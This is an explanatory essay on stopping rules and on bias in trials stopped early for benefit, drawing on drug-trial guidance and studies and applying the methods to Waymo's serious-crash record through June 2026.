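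E also behaves like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the fleet is safer than human drivers. If the fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the bets are fair, so on average the gambler still has $1 however long the betting goes on, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. If the fleet is more dangerous, the odds are against the gambler and the chance is smaller still. So a regulator who acts the first time E reaches 20 has at most a 5 percent risk of rewarding a fleet that is no safer than human drivers, even after checking every day for decades. To match the 2.5 percent risk of a false benefit that the earlier boundaries allow, the threshold would be 40.

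An invented fleet operates in a region where human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, so every 10 million miles adds 2 to the expected count. The regulator sets *r* at 0.5 and the threshold at 20. The last column shows what would have happened with one more crash, at 35 million miles.

| Miles | Expected crashes (μ) | Actual crashes (*n*) | E | E with one extra crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
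| 10 million | 2 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 20 million | 4 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 30 million | 6 | 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 40 million | 8 | 2 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| 50 million | 10 | 2 | 37.1 | 18.6 |

E in the last row is 0.5² × exp(0.5 × 10), or 0.25 × 148.4, which gives 37.1. With two crashes, E first reaches 20 at about 44 million miles. Each crash multiplies E by *r*, which is 0.5 here, so a third crash would halve it. To offset that, the fleet would have to drive about 7 million more miles, the distance over which 1.4 crashes are expected, and E would reach 20 at about 51 million miles.

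That delay seems a reasonable response to a serious crash. One bad event delays expansion by an amount that everyone could have calculated beforehand, without cancelling out a good record, and neither the company nor its critics can change the delay afterward.

If E passes 20 and a later crash lowers it below 20, the fleet has still met the threshold, because the 5 percent limit applies to E ever reaching 20. A regulator might well want to know why the record got worse, but deciding whether to halt deployment because of harm requires a separate test.

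#### Choosing the rate ratio

A lower *r* raises E faster over safe miles but lowers it more with each crash. With two crashes against ten expected, *r* = 0.2 gives an E of 119, about three times as much as *r* = 0.5. But with *r* = 0.2, each crash divides E by five. If the fleet really had half the human crash rate, the crashes would on average cancel the gains from safe miles, and the test would make no progress. With *r* = 0.5, that same fleet would typically need about 100 million miles to reach an E of 20.

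The regulator therefore should not pick *r* by looking at the company's latest results, because choosing whichever value gives the highest E brings back the problem the test was meant to solve. A regulator that doesn't know what to expect can average E over several values of *r*, as long as it fixes the values and their weights beforehand. Weighting 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally gives an E of about 54 in the last row of the example, without the extra crash.

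#### What the freedom costs

Constant checking requires more miles of data. If the regulator had committed to a single look, two crashes in about 31 million miles would have been enough at the 5 percent level, while the always-valid test requires 44 million miles. The older boundaries usually give an answer sooner in a trial with a known end and a handful of looks, but the extra miles seem worth it for a fleet with no end date and figures that anyone can check at any time.

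None of these methods can correct a bad benchmark. Suppose the hypothetical fleet drives on easier roads, where human drivers would have had 7 crashes instead of 10. Then E at 50 million miles is 8 instead of 37, well short of the threshold. The 5 percent limit covers only chance variation in the number of crashes, not a mistaken estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had. For driverless cars, a mistaken estimate may well be the bigger risk.

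### What drug regulators ask for

Drug regulators don't require a particular boundary. The most detailed recent text is the FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the American version of a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators internationally. ICH endorsed the draft on 25 June 2025. At its June 2026 meeting, the ICH assembly finalized only a guideline on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). The assembly was due to meet again that November, so anyone relying on the exact wording of E20 should check for a newer version.

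In an adaptive design, the trial's plan allows changes based on interim results, such as stopping early. Under the draft, the company must choose the number and timing of interim analyses, the anticipated rule for making changes, and the statistical methods before the trial begins. The timing can shift slightly to fit the committee's meetings. If researchers change a trial's size in response to early results and then analyse it with the usual methods, the risk of a false positive can more than double.

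Under the FDA draft, crossing a boundary isn't enough to stop a trial that is still too small or too short to show whether the treatment is safe. This minimum can rule out early looks altogether, and the draft gives preventive vaccines as a case where it often matters. Stopping for benefit also typically requires results that are "highly persuasive" in both the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence. Both matter because a very large trial can produce strong evidence of a trivial benefit, while a very small one can suggest a large benefit on weak evidence. For cars, a regulator could set a minimum mileage and a minimum reduction in crashes alongside the threshold for E.

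Secrecy about interim results is harder to transfer to AI deployment. In a trial, the draft calls for keeping interim comparisons from the company, the investigators and the patients, because people who know the results may behave differently, for instance by enrolling different patients. But a robotaxi company learns of its own crashes as they happen. If it were a few million miles short of the threshold, it could move cars to easier streets or keep them parked in bad weather. Its driving would then appear to have improved unless the benchmark fully adjusted for these changes.

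A regulator can't hide the crashes from the company, but it can have someone else do the calculation. The reason to do so appears in the FDA's 2006 guidance on data monitoring committees, which remains in force. It says that changes to a trial's endpoints or size are best made by people who haven't seen the accumulating data. A company that revises its human benchmark while watching its own record has the same conflict as someone who changes a trial after seeing its data, even if every revision is an improvement.

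The 2024 draft that would replace that text covers single-arm trials, which are much closer to a robotaxi fleet. Every patient in such a trial gets the treatment, and researchers compare the results with something outside the trial, such as records of earlier patients. The FDA notes that an independent committee can be useful there too, particularly for deciding whether to make a planned change. It strongly recommends a committee whenever participants risk death or serious harm. It also wants committees to see the results on benefit and safety together, since nobody can judge whether a harm is acceptable without knowing what patients gain.

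Drug companies have objected that some of this is excessive. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reported that a European industry federation thought companies should not have to keep justifying adaptive designs, which they use to deal with uncertainty, not to cut corners. A group representing research contractors said the draft underestimated the burden on small firms. The second complaint has some merit for driverless cars, because a start-up with a few dozen vehicles can't support the same apparatus as Waymo. But the regulator can publish a benchmark, a value of *r* and a threshold in a single page.

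### Why crossing the boundary is permission and not an order

Stopping a trial to declare success before the results reach the boundary raises the risk of a false positive above the planned level. Once the results reach the boundary, the committee is still not statistically required to stop, because continuing only passes up a chance to declare success and does not raise that risk.

A committee often has good reasons to continue a trial after it crosses the boundary. The boundary applies to one outcome, and the committee also has to consider side effects, how long it has followed patients and whether the benefit holds for all of them. In an example from the E20 draft, researchers plan to continue with whichever of two doses works better. At the interim analysis, the doses are about equally effective, but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. Following the rule mechanically could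 mean choosing the more dangerous dose. The FDA's final 2019 guidance on adaptive trials also lets a committee's recommendation depart from the planned algorithm, according to Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*.

Futility rules, which set when to give up on a treatment, usually leave the committee similar discretion. *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Rerhou Rantell, Koch and Bretz, 2025) lists non-binding futility rules among the points on which the drafters agreed easily. With a non-binding rule, a committee can continue a trial that looks hopeless without raising the risk of a false positive. Statisticians can make the boundary for success slightly easier to cross by assuming that the committee will always obey the futility rule, but if it then disobeys, the risk of a false positive can exceed the 5 percent limit.

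The same freedom would let a regulator hold back a fleet that had reached its threshold but also triggered a veto fixed in advance. The regulator should have to give such a reason publicly. Wanting more data on the deciding outcome is not a good enough reason, because the regulator decided how much was enough when it set the threshold.

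## Correcting early results that look too good

A stopping boundary limits false positives, but the measured benefit can still be inaccurate when an effective treatment crosses the boundary. Truncated trials, which stop early because the treatment appears to work, tend to exaggerate how well it works. Anyone who uses such a result to decide how fast to expand a treatment or a fleet needs to know how large the exaggeration is.

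### Why lucky trials stop first

The MUSEC trial tested whether cannabis extract relieves muscle stiffness in people with multiple sclerosis. It had one interim analysis, with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, simulated 100,000 trials of this design for each of three true effect sizes. A simulated trial could stop early only if the share of patients who got relief was at least 15.8 percentage points higher with the extract than with the placebo.

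Suppose the true difference is 10 points and the standard error at the interim analysis is about 5.7 points. Most trials then fall short of the 15.8-point boundary and continue. About 15 percent reach it and stop, and their estimates average 18.8 points, nearly double the true difference. This happens even when nobody running the trials makes a mistake, because a trial is more likely to reach the boundary when patients on the extract happen to do well or patients on the placebo happen to do badly.

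| True difference (points) | Trials that stop early | Average estimate if stopped | Average estimate if continued | Average over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 18.8 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| 14 | 37% | 19.7 | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| 18 | 65% | 21.2 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

The trials that continue had less lucky early results, so their final estimates are somewhat low. Across all trials, these underestimates nearly cancel out the overestimates from trials that stopped early.

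The exaggeration is worst when a trial had little chance of stopping, so a result that surprises everyone deserves the most suspicion. If the true difference is 18 points, most trials stop, including many with ordinary luck, and their average is only about 3 points too high. Walter, Guyatt and colleagues (2019) derived formulas for these errors in *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)* and also concluded that the exaggeration is worst when stopping is unlikely.

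The always-valid test for fleets has this problem too. A fleet is more likely to reach the threshold just after a lucky stretch without crashes, so the crash rate measured up to that point tends to be lower than the true rate.

### What happened in real trials

*Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) reviews 143 such trials, mostly of drugs for heart disease, cancer and HIV. The typical trial stopped after only 66 patients had the outcome that decided it. The median relative risk, which is the rate of the outcome in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group, was 0.53. Few treatments reduce risk by that much, 47 percent. The smallest trials had the biggest effects, and no trial with more than 195 outcomes had a relative risk below 0.50.

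The math behind stopping thresholds explains much of this pattern. In a trial with two equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of events. With 66 events, that is about 0.25, so the treatment has to appear to halve the event rate to reach a *z* of 2.8, the O'Brien-Fleming threshold for a single look halfway through. With 500 events, an apparent reduction of 22 percent is enough. A small trial of a modestly effective drug can therefore stop early only if chance makes the drug's effect look much larger than it is.

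The 143 trials alone can't show how much of the reported benefit was luck, since some of the drugs may really have been that good. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early with 424 that did not, covering the same 63 medical questions. The reviewers who judged whether two trials matched could not see the results.

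For each question, they divided the relative risk in the truncated trials by the relative risk in the others. The average ratio was 0.71 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials found a 20 percent reduction in risk (a relative risk of 0.8), the truncated trials would on average show a relative risk of 0.8 × 0.71, or 0.57, which is a 43 percent reduction and more than twice as large.

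The large gaps, with a ratio of 0.75 or lower, occurred when the truncated trials had fewer than 500 events. After Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of events, using a formal stopping rule made no clear difference.

For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials together did not show a statistically significant benefit. In a few of those 39, though, the other trials had fewer than 20 events in total, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

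### The statisticians' objection

Four letters to *JAMA*, which had published the comparison, disputed its interpretation. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, thought the comparison contained a logical error. They likened it to a clinical trial in which researchers wait to see how patients do, then put those who did well in the treatment group and the rest in the control group. The sorting alone would make the treatment look very effective. Trials are likewise put in the truncated group because of their results, which guarantees a gap between the groups.

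Goodman, Berry (a different Berry) and Wittes made a similar argument. If every trial ran to completion, the ones with the largest final effects would mostly have had large interim effects too. Those are the trials that would have stopped early if stopping had been allowed. Comparing truncated trials with the rest is therefore much like comparing trials with large effects to trials with small ones.

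In the MUSEC simulation, when the true difference is 10 points, the stopped trials average 18.8 and the continuing ones 8.7. The stopped trials' average is therefore 2.2 times that of the continuing trials, but only 1.9 times the true difference. Sorting the trials this way lowers the continuing group's average as well as raising the stopped group's, so the 0.71 figure probably overstates the error.

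Bassler and colleagues had also compared the truncated trials with all trials on the same question, including the truncated ones. That gave a ratio of 0.85, which would make a 20 percent reduction look like 32 percent. This figure probably errs in the other direction, because it partly compares each truncated trial with itself. In their reply to the letters, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori argued that the overestimate is substantial whether the right figure is 0.71, 0.85 or something in between.

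The rest of the disagreement is largely about what "bias" means. Goodman, Berry and Wittes treat it as a property of a procedure, averaged over every trial that uses it, and argue that the word can't logically apply to a selected subset of results. By that standard, stopping boundaries cause little bias. Goodman (2007), in *Stopping at nothing?*, concluded that the average estimate from trials with such boundaries differs minimally from the true value. Walter and colleagues, who include Guyatt and Bassler from the other side of the dispute, later put the overall bias at usually less than 10 percent of the true benefit, which confirms the three critics' point about the procedure as a whole.

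But a doctor or an official who reads about a trial that stopped early is looking at one selected trial, not an average over all trials. The column with 18.8 in the table above applies to that reader, and low estimates from unlucky trials elsewhere don't correct the one they are reading. The gap is real for this reader, and the selection causes it.

#### When the exaggeration is small

Some of the critics had evidence that early results often hold up. According to Bassler and colleagues, Freidlin and Korn's 2009 simulation suggested that when a treatment's true effect is large, the result at an early stop differs little from the result after full follow-up. A review of real cancer trials by Korn and others also found few substantial differences. Bassler and colleagues objected that neither study covered treatments with a small effect or none, where luck distorts results most. Comparing a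 trial's early results with its later follow-up has another weakness, because the later results include the early ones, lucky or not, so the two will tend to agree.

Korn, Freidlin and Mooney also found a bad match in the 2010 comparison. Two trials of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, had reported early that it roughly halved the rate of recurrence or death in women after surgery to remove their tumours. The comparison set them against three other trials with a much weaker average result, but two of those three had tested the drug in women whose cancer had already spread. The only one in similar patients had found an effect at least as large as the truncated trials had. The criticism is fair, but it applies to one question out of 63. In the reply, Guyatt and colleagues pointed out that blood and cancer trials as a group had a ratio of 0.75, about the same as the others.

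Stopping a trial early does not always exaggerate the benefit. Donaldson's older paper, *A simulated sequential analysis based on data from two MRC trials*, applied a sequential stopping rule to data from a completed lung cancer trial. Under that rule, the trial would have stopped after 67 deaths with a hazard ratio (a relative risk that takes account of timing) of 0.47. The real trial continued to 147 deaths and ended with a hazard ratio of 0.44, so stopping early would have slightly understated the benefit.

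The critics' most practical point is that an average across several trials of the same treatment should include the ones that stopped early. A trial that could have stopped early but ran to completion tends to understate the benefit, by about 10 to 20 percent if the data are checked once, at the halfway point, according to *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*. Averaging only those trials would make a good treatment look worse than it is, a bias that Schou and Marschner (2011) examined in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*. Including both kinds gives an average that is close to unbiased.

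This works only if other trials exist, and a famous early success might discourage researchers from running them. Guyatt and colleagues called this a possible "freezing effect", but it may be weaker than they feared. Murad, Guyatt and colleagues (2017) found in *Randomized trials addressing a similar question are commonly published after a trial* that such trials often follow.

### A million simulated trials

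In a simulation, researchers know every treatment's true effect, so they don't need a comparison group that the sorting has distorted. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials modelled on a real trial of low-dose warfarin for preventing blood clots. Each had about 500 patients and one interim analysis.

The answer depends on how good new drugs usually are, so the researchers asked four doctors and four pharmacists who review drugs. The panel estimated that 50 percent of new preventive drugs do nothing, 39 percent cut the rate of the outcome by about 15 percent, 5 percent cut it by about 35 percent, 1 percent cut it by about 60 percent, and the other 5 percent make things worse.

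About 47,000 of the million trials stopped early. The table compares them with similar trials that ran to the end and reached statistical significance, and with much larger trials that stopped early, modelled on a blood-pressure trial with more than 9,000 patients. All the figures are medians.

| Simulated trials | Events | Observed reduction | True reduction | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
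| Typical size, stopped early | 72 | 54.8% | 38.6% | 14.9 |
| Typical size, run to the end | 194 | 32.3% | 27.0% | 5.3 |
| Large, stopped early | 588 | 28.1% | 26.0% | 2.3 |

In the typical trial that stopped early, the true reduction was roughly two thirds of the observed one. But the large trials that stopped early were more accurate than the small trials that ran to the end. The number of events affected accuracy more than early stopping did. Liu and Garrison found that trials of any kind needed about 250 events to keep the overestimate below 5 percentage points.

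Using a stricter boundary reduced the overestimate less than waiting for more events. Raising the required *z* from 2 to 3 reduced the typical overestimate only from 15.7 to 14.5 points, and at 4 it was still 11.1. Under more pessimistic assumptions about new drugs, the overestimate grew to 23.9 points, because when good drugs are rare, a larger share of apparent successes is due to luck.

The trials that ran to the end also overestimated the benefit, because the table includes only those that reached significance. Any record that gets attention for being impressive has been selected in a similar way. If ten companies run driverless fleets and a newspaper writes about the one with the best safety record, that record probably reflects both good driving and luck, even if no trial was stopped early.

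Crossing a boundary early is still strong evidence that a treatment works, though it is weak evidence of how well it works. Half of the drugs in the simulation were assumed to have no effect, yet the drugs in the typical truncated trials had a true reduction of 38.6 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of the truncated trials had tested a harmful drug.

The event counts should not become rules for driverless cars, because the drugs in the simulation mostly had modest benefits. Liu and Garrison say that treatments with much larger expected benefits, such as vaccines, would need a separate simulation. If a fleet really has 90 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, it will cross almost any stopping boundary without unusual luck, so stopping early will exaggerate its benefit very little. But a regulator doesn't know beforehand whether the fleet is that good.

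### Three ways to correct the estimate

All four letters accepted that trials stopped early overestimate benefit, and Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming complained that researchers don't use the available corrections as often as they should. Researchers in fact rarely used them. Only 5 of the 143 trials in the 2005 review had adjusted the estimate of benefit itself for the early stop. Robertson and colleagues report that three of a later set of 46 trials that stopped early for any reason disclosed a correction.

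#### Averaging over every possible ending

An unconditional correction subtracts the average error expected across all trials, both those that stop early and those that continue. The correction is small because overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel. In MUSEC, which narrowly missed its stopping boundary and continued, the uncorrected difference was 13.7 points, and unconditional corrections reduced it to between 12.8 and 13.4.

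If a trial stops at its first and only interim analysis, the standard unconditional corrections leave its result unchanged. They are right on average only because they adjust the results of trials that continue, so they are of little use to someone interpreting a trial that stopped early.

#### Allowing for the fact that the trial stopped

A conditional correction starts from the way the trial ended. For a trial that stopped, it looks for the true effect that would produce the observed result on average among trials that stop. With a true effect θ, a boundary *c* and a standard error *s*, that average is:

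θ + *s* × φ(*a*) / (1 − Φ(*a*)), where *a* = (*c* − θ) / *s*

As before, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the probability below a given point. In the MUSEC design, *c* is 15.8 and *s* is 5.65. If θ is 10, then *a* is 1.03, the fraction is about 1.55, and the average is 10 + 5.65 × 1.55, or about 18.8. So if a trial of this design stopped with an observed difference of 18.8 points, the corrected estimate would be 10.

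The same calculation shows a weakness of the method, which is that a small change in the data can greatly change the corrected estimate. An observed difference of 21.2 points would give a corrected estimate of 18, while a difference of 17.5, less than 4 points lower, would give about zero. When a trial has only just crossed its boundary, we can't use the correction to distinguish a mediocre treatment from a useless one, and it may well underestimate the benefit of a good one.

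Conditional corrections can also raise an estimate. MUSEC continued, which suggests that its early patients had been unlucky, and the two conditional corrections gave 17.2 and 19.1 points. Because the available corrections give such different answers, a company could easily pick the most flattering one. Robertson and colleagues advise researchers to name the main correction before the trial begins and to report the uncorrected estimate alongside the corrected one.

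#### Shrinking towards what is plausible

Goodman, Berry and Wittes preferred shrinkage, which combines the new data with a prior, an estimate of the effect's likely size made before seeing the data. Shrinkage moves estimates based on little data a long way towards the prior but hardly changes those based on a lot of data.

For crash counts, the calculation needs only addition and division. The regulator expresses the prior as an imaginary record, with a number of actual crashes and a number expected from human drivers. Then:

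Estimated crash rate, relative to human drivers = (prior crashes + actual crashes) / (prior expected + expected)

This is the usual Bayesian estimate for Poisson counts with a gamma prior, a common choice for rates. The invented fleet in the last section had 2 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 10, an apparent reduction of 80 percent. Suppose the regulator expected a reduction of about 40 percent, based on other fleets, and weighted this expectation as if it had already seen 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 5. The estimate becomes (3 + 2) / (5 + 10), or 0.33, a reduction of 67 percent. A more sceptical regulator might start by assuming no benefit, with 5 crashes where human drivers would have had 5.

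| Fleet's record | Uncorrected reduction | Prior of 40% reduction | Prior of no benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 crashes, 10 expected | 80% | 67% | 53% |
| 20 crashes, 100 expected | 80% | 78% | 76% |

The choice of prior matters a great deal with the small record, though it would hardly matter with ten times the data. Critics will reasonably ask where the prior came from, so the regulator should publish it, along with the threshold for E, before the data arrive.

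Shrinkage suits a fleet better than the other two corrections because it doesn't require a planned end or a list of planned looks. The shrunken estimate is right on average, whatever day the regulator chose to look at the record, but only if the prior accurately describes the fleets that come up for a decision.

A regulator can also check a fleet's early result by separately calculating the crash rate for the miles driven after the fleet crossed the threshold. A trial usually loses this check when it stops. Luck helped determine when the fleet crossed the threshold, but it did not bias the later miles in this way. Robertson and colleagues note that when a trial continues, the data collected after the interim analysis are also free of this bias, but are too few to give a precise answer alone. A growing fleet soon drives more miles after crossing the threshold than it had driven before. New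 roads and new software could also change the crash rate, so a worse later result would not prove that the early one was lucky.

### When the size of the benefit matters

For some decisions, an exaggerated benefit does no harm. If officials only want to know whether a fleet is safer than the drivers it would replace, estimates of 80, 67 and 53 percent all lead to the same conclusion. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming likewise argued that when a treatment clearly saves lives, it is seriously problematic ethically to keep giving some trial patients the inferior option just to measure the benefit more precisely, particularly when statisticians can correct the estimate.

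The size of the benefit matters when it has to outweigh a harm. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes a year over the miles a fleet would take over, and expansion would also do as much harm as 60 serious crashes, perhaps through the lost exercise that Barnard worries about. An 80 percent reduction in crashes would leave a net benefit equivalent to preventing 20 crashes, and a 67 percent reduction would leave a net benefit of 7. At 53 percent, expansion would do more harm than good.

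Often nobody has measured the harm, partly because the trial stopped early. Robertson and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin E in premature babies that ended after about half of the planned number had enrolled, because the babies given the vitamin had less bleeding in the skull. When researchers later combined the evidence, they found that vitamin E increased the risk of sepsis, which the trial had failed to detect. A trial like this may overstate the benefit and also miss the harm. The reassuring figure from the simulation, that fewer than 1 percent of truncated trials had tested a harmful drug, doesn't cover such cases because it includes only harm to the outcome that the trial was judged by.

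Other good results from the same record are less reassuring than they seem. The FDA's guidance on adaptive trials, which Robertson and colleagues quote, warns that any endpoint correlated with the one the decision was based on can be biased too. If a fleet has been lucky with serious crashes, it has probably had some luck with airbag crashes and injuries as well, because these measures count many of the same crashes.

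Guyatt and colleagues concluded that stopping early is ethically problematic when there are few events and patients need an accurate figure, either because the treatment has important harms or costs or because good alternatives exist. Both conditions can easily apply to a decision to subsidise driverless cars, which compete with buses and safer streets for the same money. A regulator could let the fleet expand once E crosses its threshold, but should use the shrunken estimate to judge how much harm or expense the expansion is worth.

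## Testing the Waymo record against a stopping rule

Nobody set a stopping rule for Waymo before its cars began carrying passengers, so any test of its record comes after the fact. The test is still useful because the result isn't close. On serious-injury-or-worse crashes, Waymo's record crossed the always-valid threshold by early 2025. By June 2026, the benchmark crash rate for human drivers would have had to be roughly six times too high to reverse the result. It is harder to determine whether the benchmark could be that wrong.

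### A control group made of police records

Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from state crash databases and government estimates of how far people drive. Scanlon and colleagues published the first version in 2024, and Kusano and colleagues extended it in 2025.

The human crash rate is based on police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and divides their crashes by the miles people drove on those roads. A national average would be misleading because human crash rates vary so much between cities. In Waymo's June 2026 figures, human drivers have 0.39 serious-injury-or-worse crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

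Crash rates also vary within a city, and robotaxis spend more time than most cars in dense areas, where crashes are more common. Chen and colleagues therefore divided each city into squares of about half a square mile and weighted each square's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and do three quarters of their driving in the suburbs. They average 3 crashes per million miles overall, but a fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 5. Introducing this adjustment raised Waymo's injury benchmark by 29 percent and its airbag benchmark by 18 percent (Waymo, 2025).

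The researchers then correct the injury benchmark for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are never reported to police. They divide the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Without this correction, Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. They don't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments, so those are, if anything, too low.

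Finally, the benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles is as dangerous as they are, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so comparing a typical fleet with the rate of crashes per mile would make it look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

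Because the method counts vehicles instead of crashes, multiplying the number of crashes Waymo avoids per mile by the country's total mileage would exaggerate the national benefit. While a fleet is small, the method counts almost every prevented crash once. If driverless cars did all the driving, it would count most of them twice, once for each car.

### The record through June 2026

Waymo's latest data release as of late November 2026, announced on 24 September, covers 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo has been updating the data about every three months, so figures through September may well appear in December.

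Waymo's summary gives percentages and the number of crashes avoided, from which the crash counts can be calculated. It reports 94.82 percent fewer serious-injury-or-worse crashes, or 55 fewer. The expected number is therefore 55 / 0.9482, or 58, and the actual number is 3. The city figures imply the same total, with two crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere.

| Outcome | Reduction | Actual crashes | Expected from human drivers |
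|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Any injury | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |

The usual approximations for a confidence interval are poor with only three crashes, but the Poisson distribution gives an exact interval. If the fleet's true average over this distance were 8.77 crashes, it would have a 2.5 percent chance of three or fewer, and if the average were 0.62, it would have a 2.5 percent chance of three or more. Dividing both averages by 58 gives a crash rate between 1 and 15 percent of the human rate, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 85 to 99 percent.

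This interval does not include any error in the human benchmark. That is reasonable for random error, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. Waymo's calculations show that the interval hardly changes once the benchmark is based on more than 100 million miles.

The shrinkage formula from the last section lowers the estimate only a little. A regulator who initially expected a 40 percent reduction would estimate a 90 percent reduction, and one who expected no benefit would estimate 87 percent.

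### When the record crossed the boundary

With *r* set at 0.5, three crashes against 58 expected give:

E = 0.5³ × exp(0.5 × 58) ≈ 490 billion

The threshold was 20. A number this large mostly shows that chance is no longer a serious explanation. It doesn't mean the odds are 490 billion to one that Waymo is safer, because the chance that the benchmark is wrong is far greater than one in 490 billion.

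With three crashes, E reaches 20 when the expected count is 10.2. At 0.21 expected crashes per million miles, that takes about 48 million miles. Waymo had driven about 50 million by the end of 2024, so the record would have crossed the boundary around then even if all three crashes had already happened. Reaching the stricter threshold of 40 takes about 55 million miles, which Waymo passed early in 2025.

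Choosing *r* after seeing the data could have biased the test, but other choices give similar results. With *r* at 0.2, the record would have crossed slightly earlier. At 0.8, a poor choice for a fleet this good, it would have needed about 87 million miles to cross. Waymo passed that distance before the end of June 2025, the cut-off for the data in Slotkin's essay. The record he cited would have satisfied a reasonable stopping rule.

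The evidence is much less even when the cities are separate:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Expected | Actual | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32.6 | 2 | About 3 million |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | About 150 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 58 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 2.6 |

Waymo's charts show a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Austin and Atlanta. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of having no serious crashes. Officials there have good evidence about injuries of any kind, but for serious injuries they are relying on data from the other cities.

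### How wrong the benchmark would have to be

If the benchmark overstates the human crash rate, correcting it lowers both the expected number of crashes and the apparent benefit. The table shows what three crashes would mean for different amounts of overstatement.

| Benchmark too high by a factor of | Expected crashes | Reduction (95% interval) | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 58 | 95% (85–99) | 490 billion |
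| 2 | 29 | 90% (70–98) | 250,000 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 79% (40–96) | 180 |
| 6 | 9.7 | 69% (9–94) | 16 |

E falls below 20 if the benchmark is about 5.7 times too high, and the exact interval begins to include no benefit at about 6.6 times. The best estimate would show Waymo's cars to be as dangerous as human drivers only if the benchmark were about 19 times too high. An objection can therefore be correct and still leave most of the result intact, so it helps to estimate how much each one would change the result.

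#### The company marks its own work

Waymo counts its own miles, and no federal rule makes it publish them. But it must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate gaps. To produce this result by exaggerating its mileage, Waymo would have had to report nearly six miles for each one it drove.

Undercounting serious crashes is a more realistic worry, because Waymo can't classify a crash as serious until it gets the police report. Three missed crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 percent, and ten would lower it to 78 percent. But E would stay above 20 unless Waymo had missed more than 30 crashes.

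Waymo also chooses which comparisons to display. In June 2025 it stopped showing police-reported crashes on its website, and that September it announced the end of its comparison for crashes with any property damage. Both decisions were defensible, because California's police records miss many minor crashes and a change in federal reporting rules had made the property-damage figures impossible to compare with human ones. But in the published study of the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's advantage over human drivers was smaller for police-reported crashes (55 percent) than for crashes with injuries (80 percent), so dropping the police-reported comparison made the page look better, though the figures remained available to download.

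To Waymo's credit, it publishes enough data for outsiders to check its arithmetic, and some have. In its October 2024 release notes, Waymo thanked two readers whose comments led to some of that month's changes. In the same release, it began counting crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity, which increased its total.

#### Empty cars

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. During those miles, a car has no occupants to injure and does nothing useful for a passenger.

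We can put an upper limit on the effect of both problems. Suppose half of Waymo's miles were driven empty and an empty car could never be in a serious crash, although in reality it can hit a pedestrian. Then only half the mileage would count, and the expected number of crashes would be 29. Comparing Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers covering only the miles that carried passengers gives the same figure. Either way, the reduction would be 90 percent.

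Airbag counts, which don't depend on passengers, support the same conclusion. Airbags in Waymo's own cars deployed about 95 percent less often than the benchmark rate, so the cars are in far fewer severe impacts.

#### Drunk drivers and old cars

The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for a public health decision, because robotaxis might replace these drivers' trips. The comparison doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo's researchers model such a driver in simulations, but they can't calculate a crash rate for one, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

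This objection would reverse the result only if removing impaired and distracted drivers eliminated more than 80 percent of serious human crashes. A much smaller share would still change the answer considerably for a reader asking whether Waymo beats a careful driver. If careful drivers had serious crashes at a third of the average rate, Waymo's reduction relative to them would be about 84 percent, with an interval starting at 55 percent.

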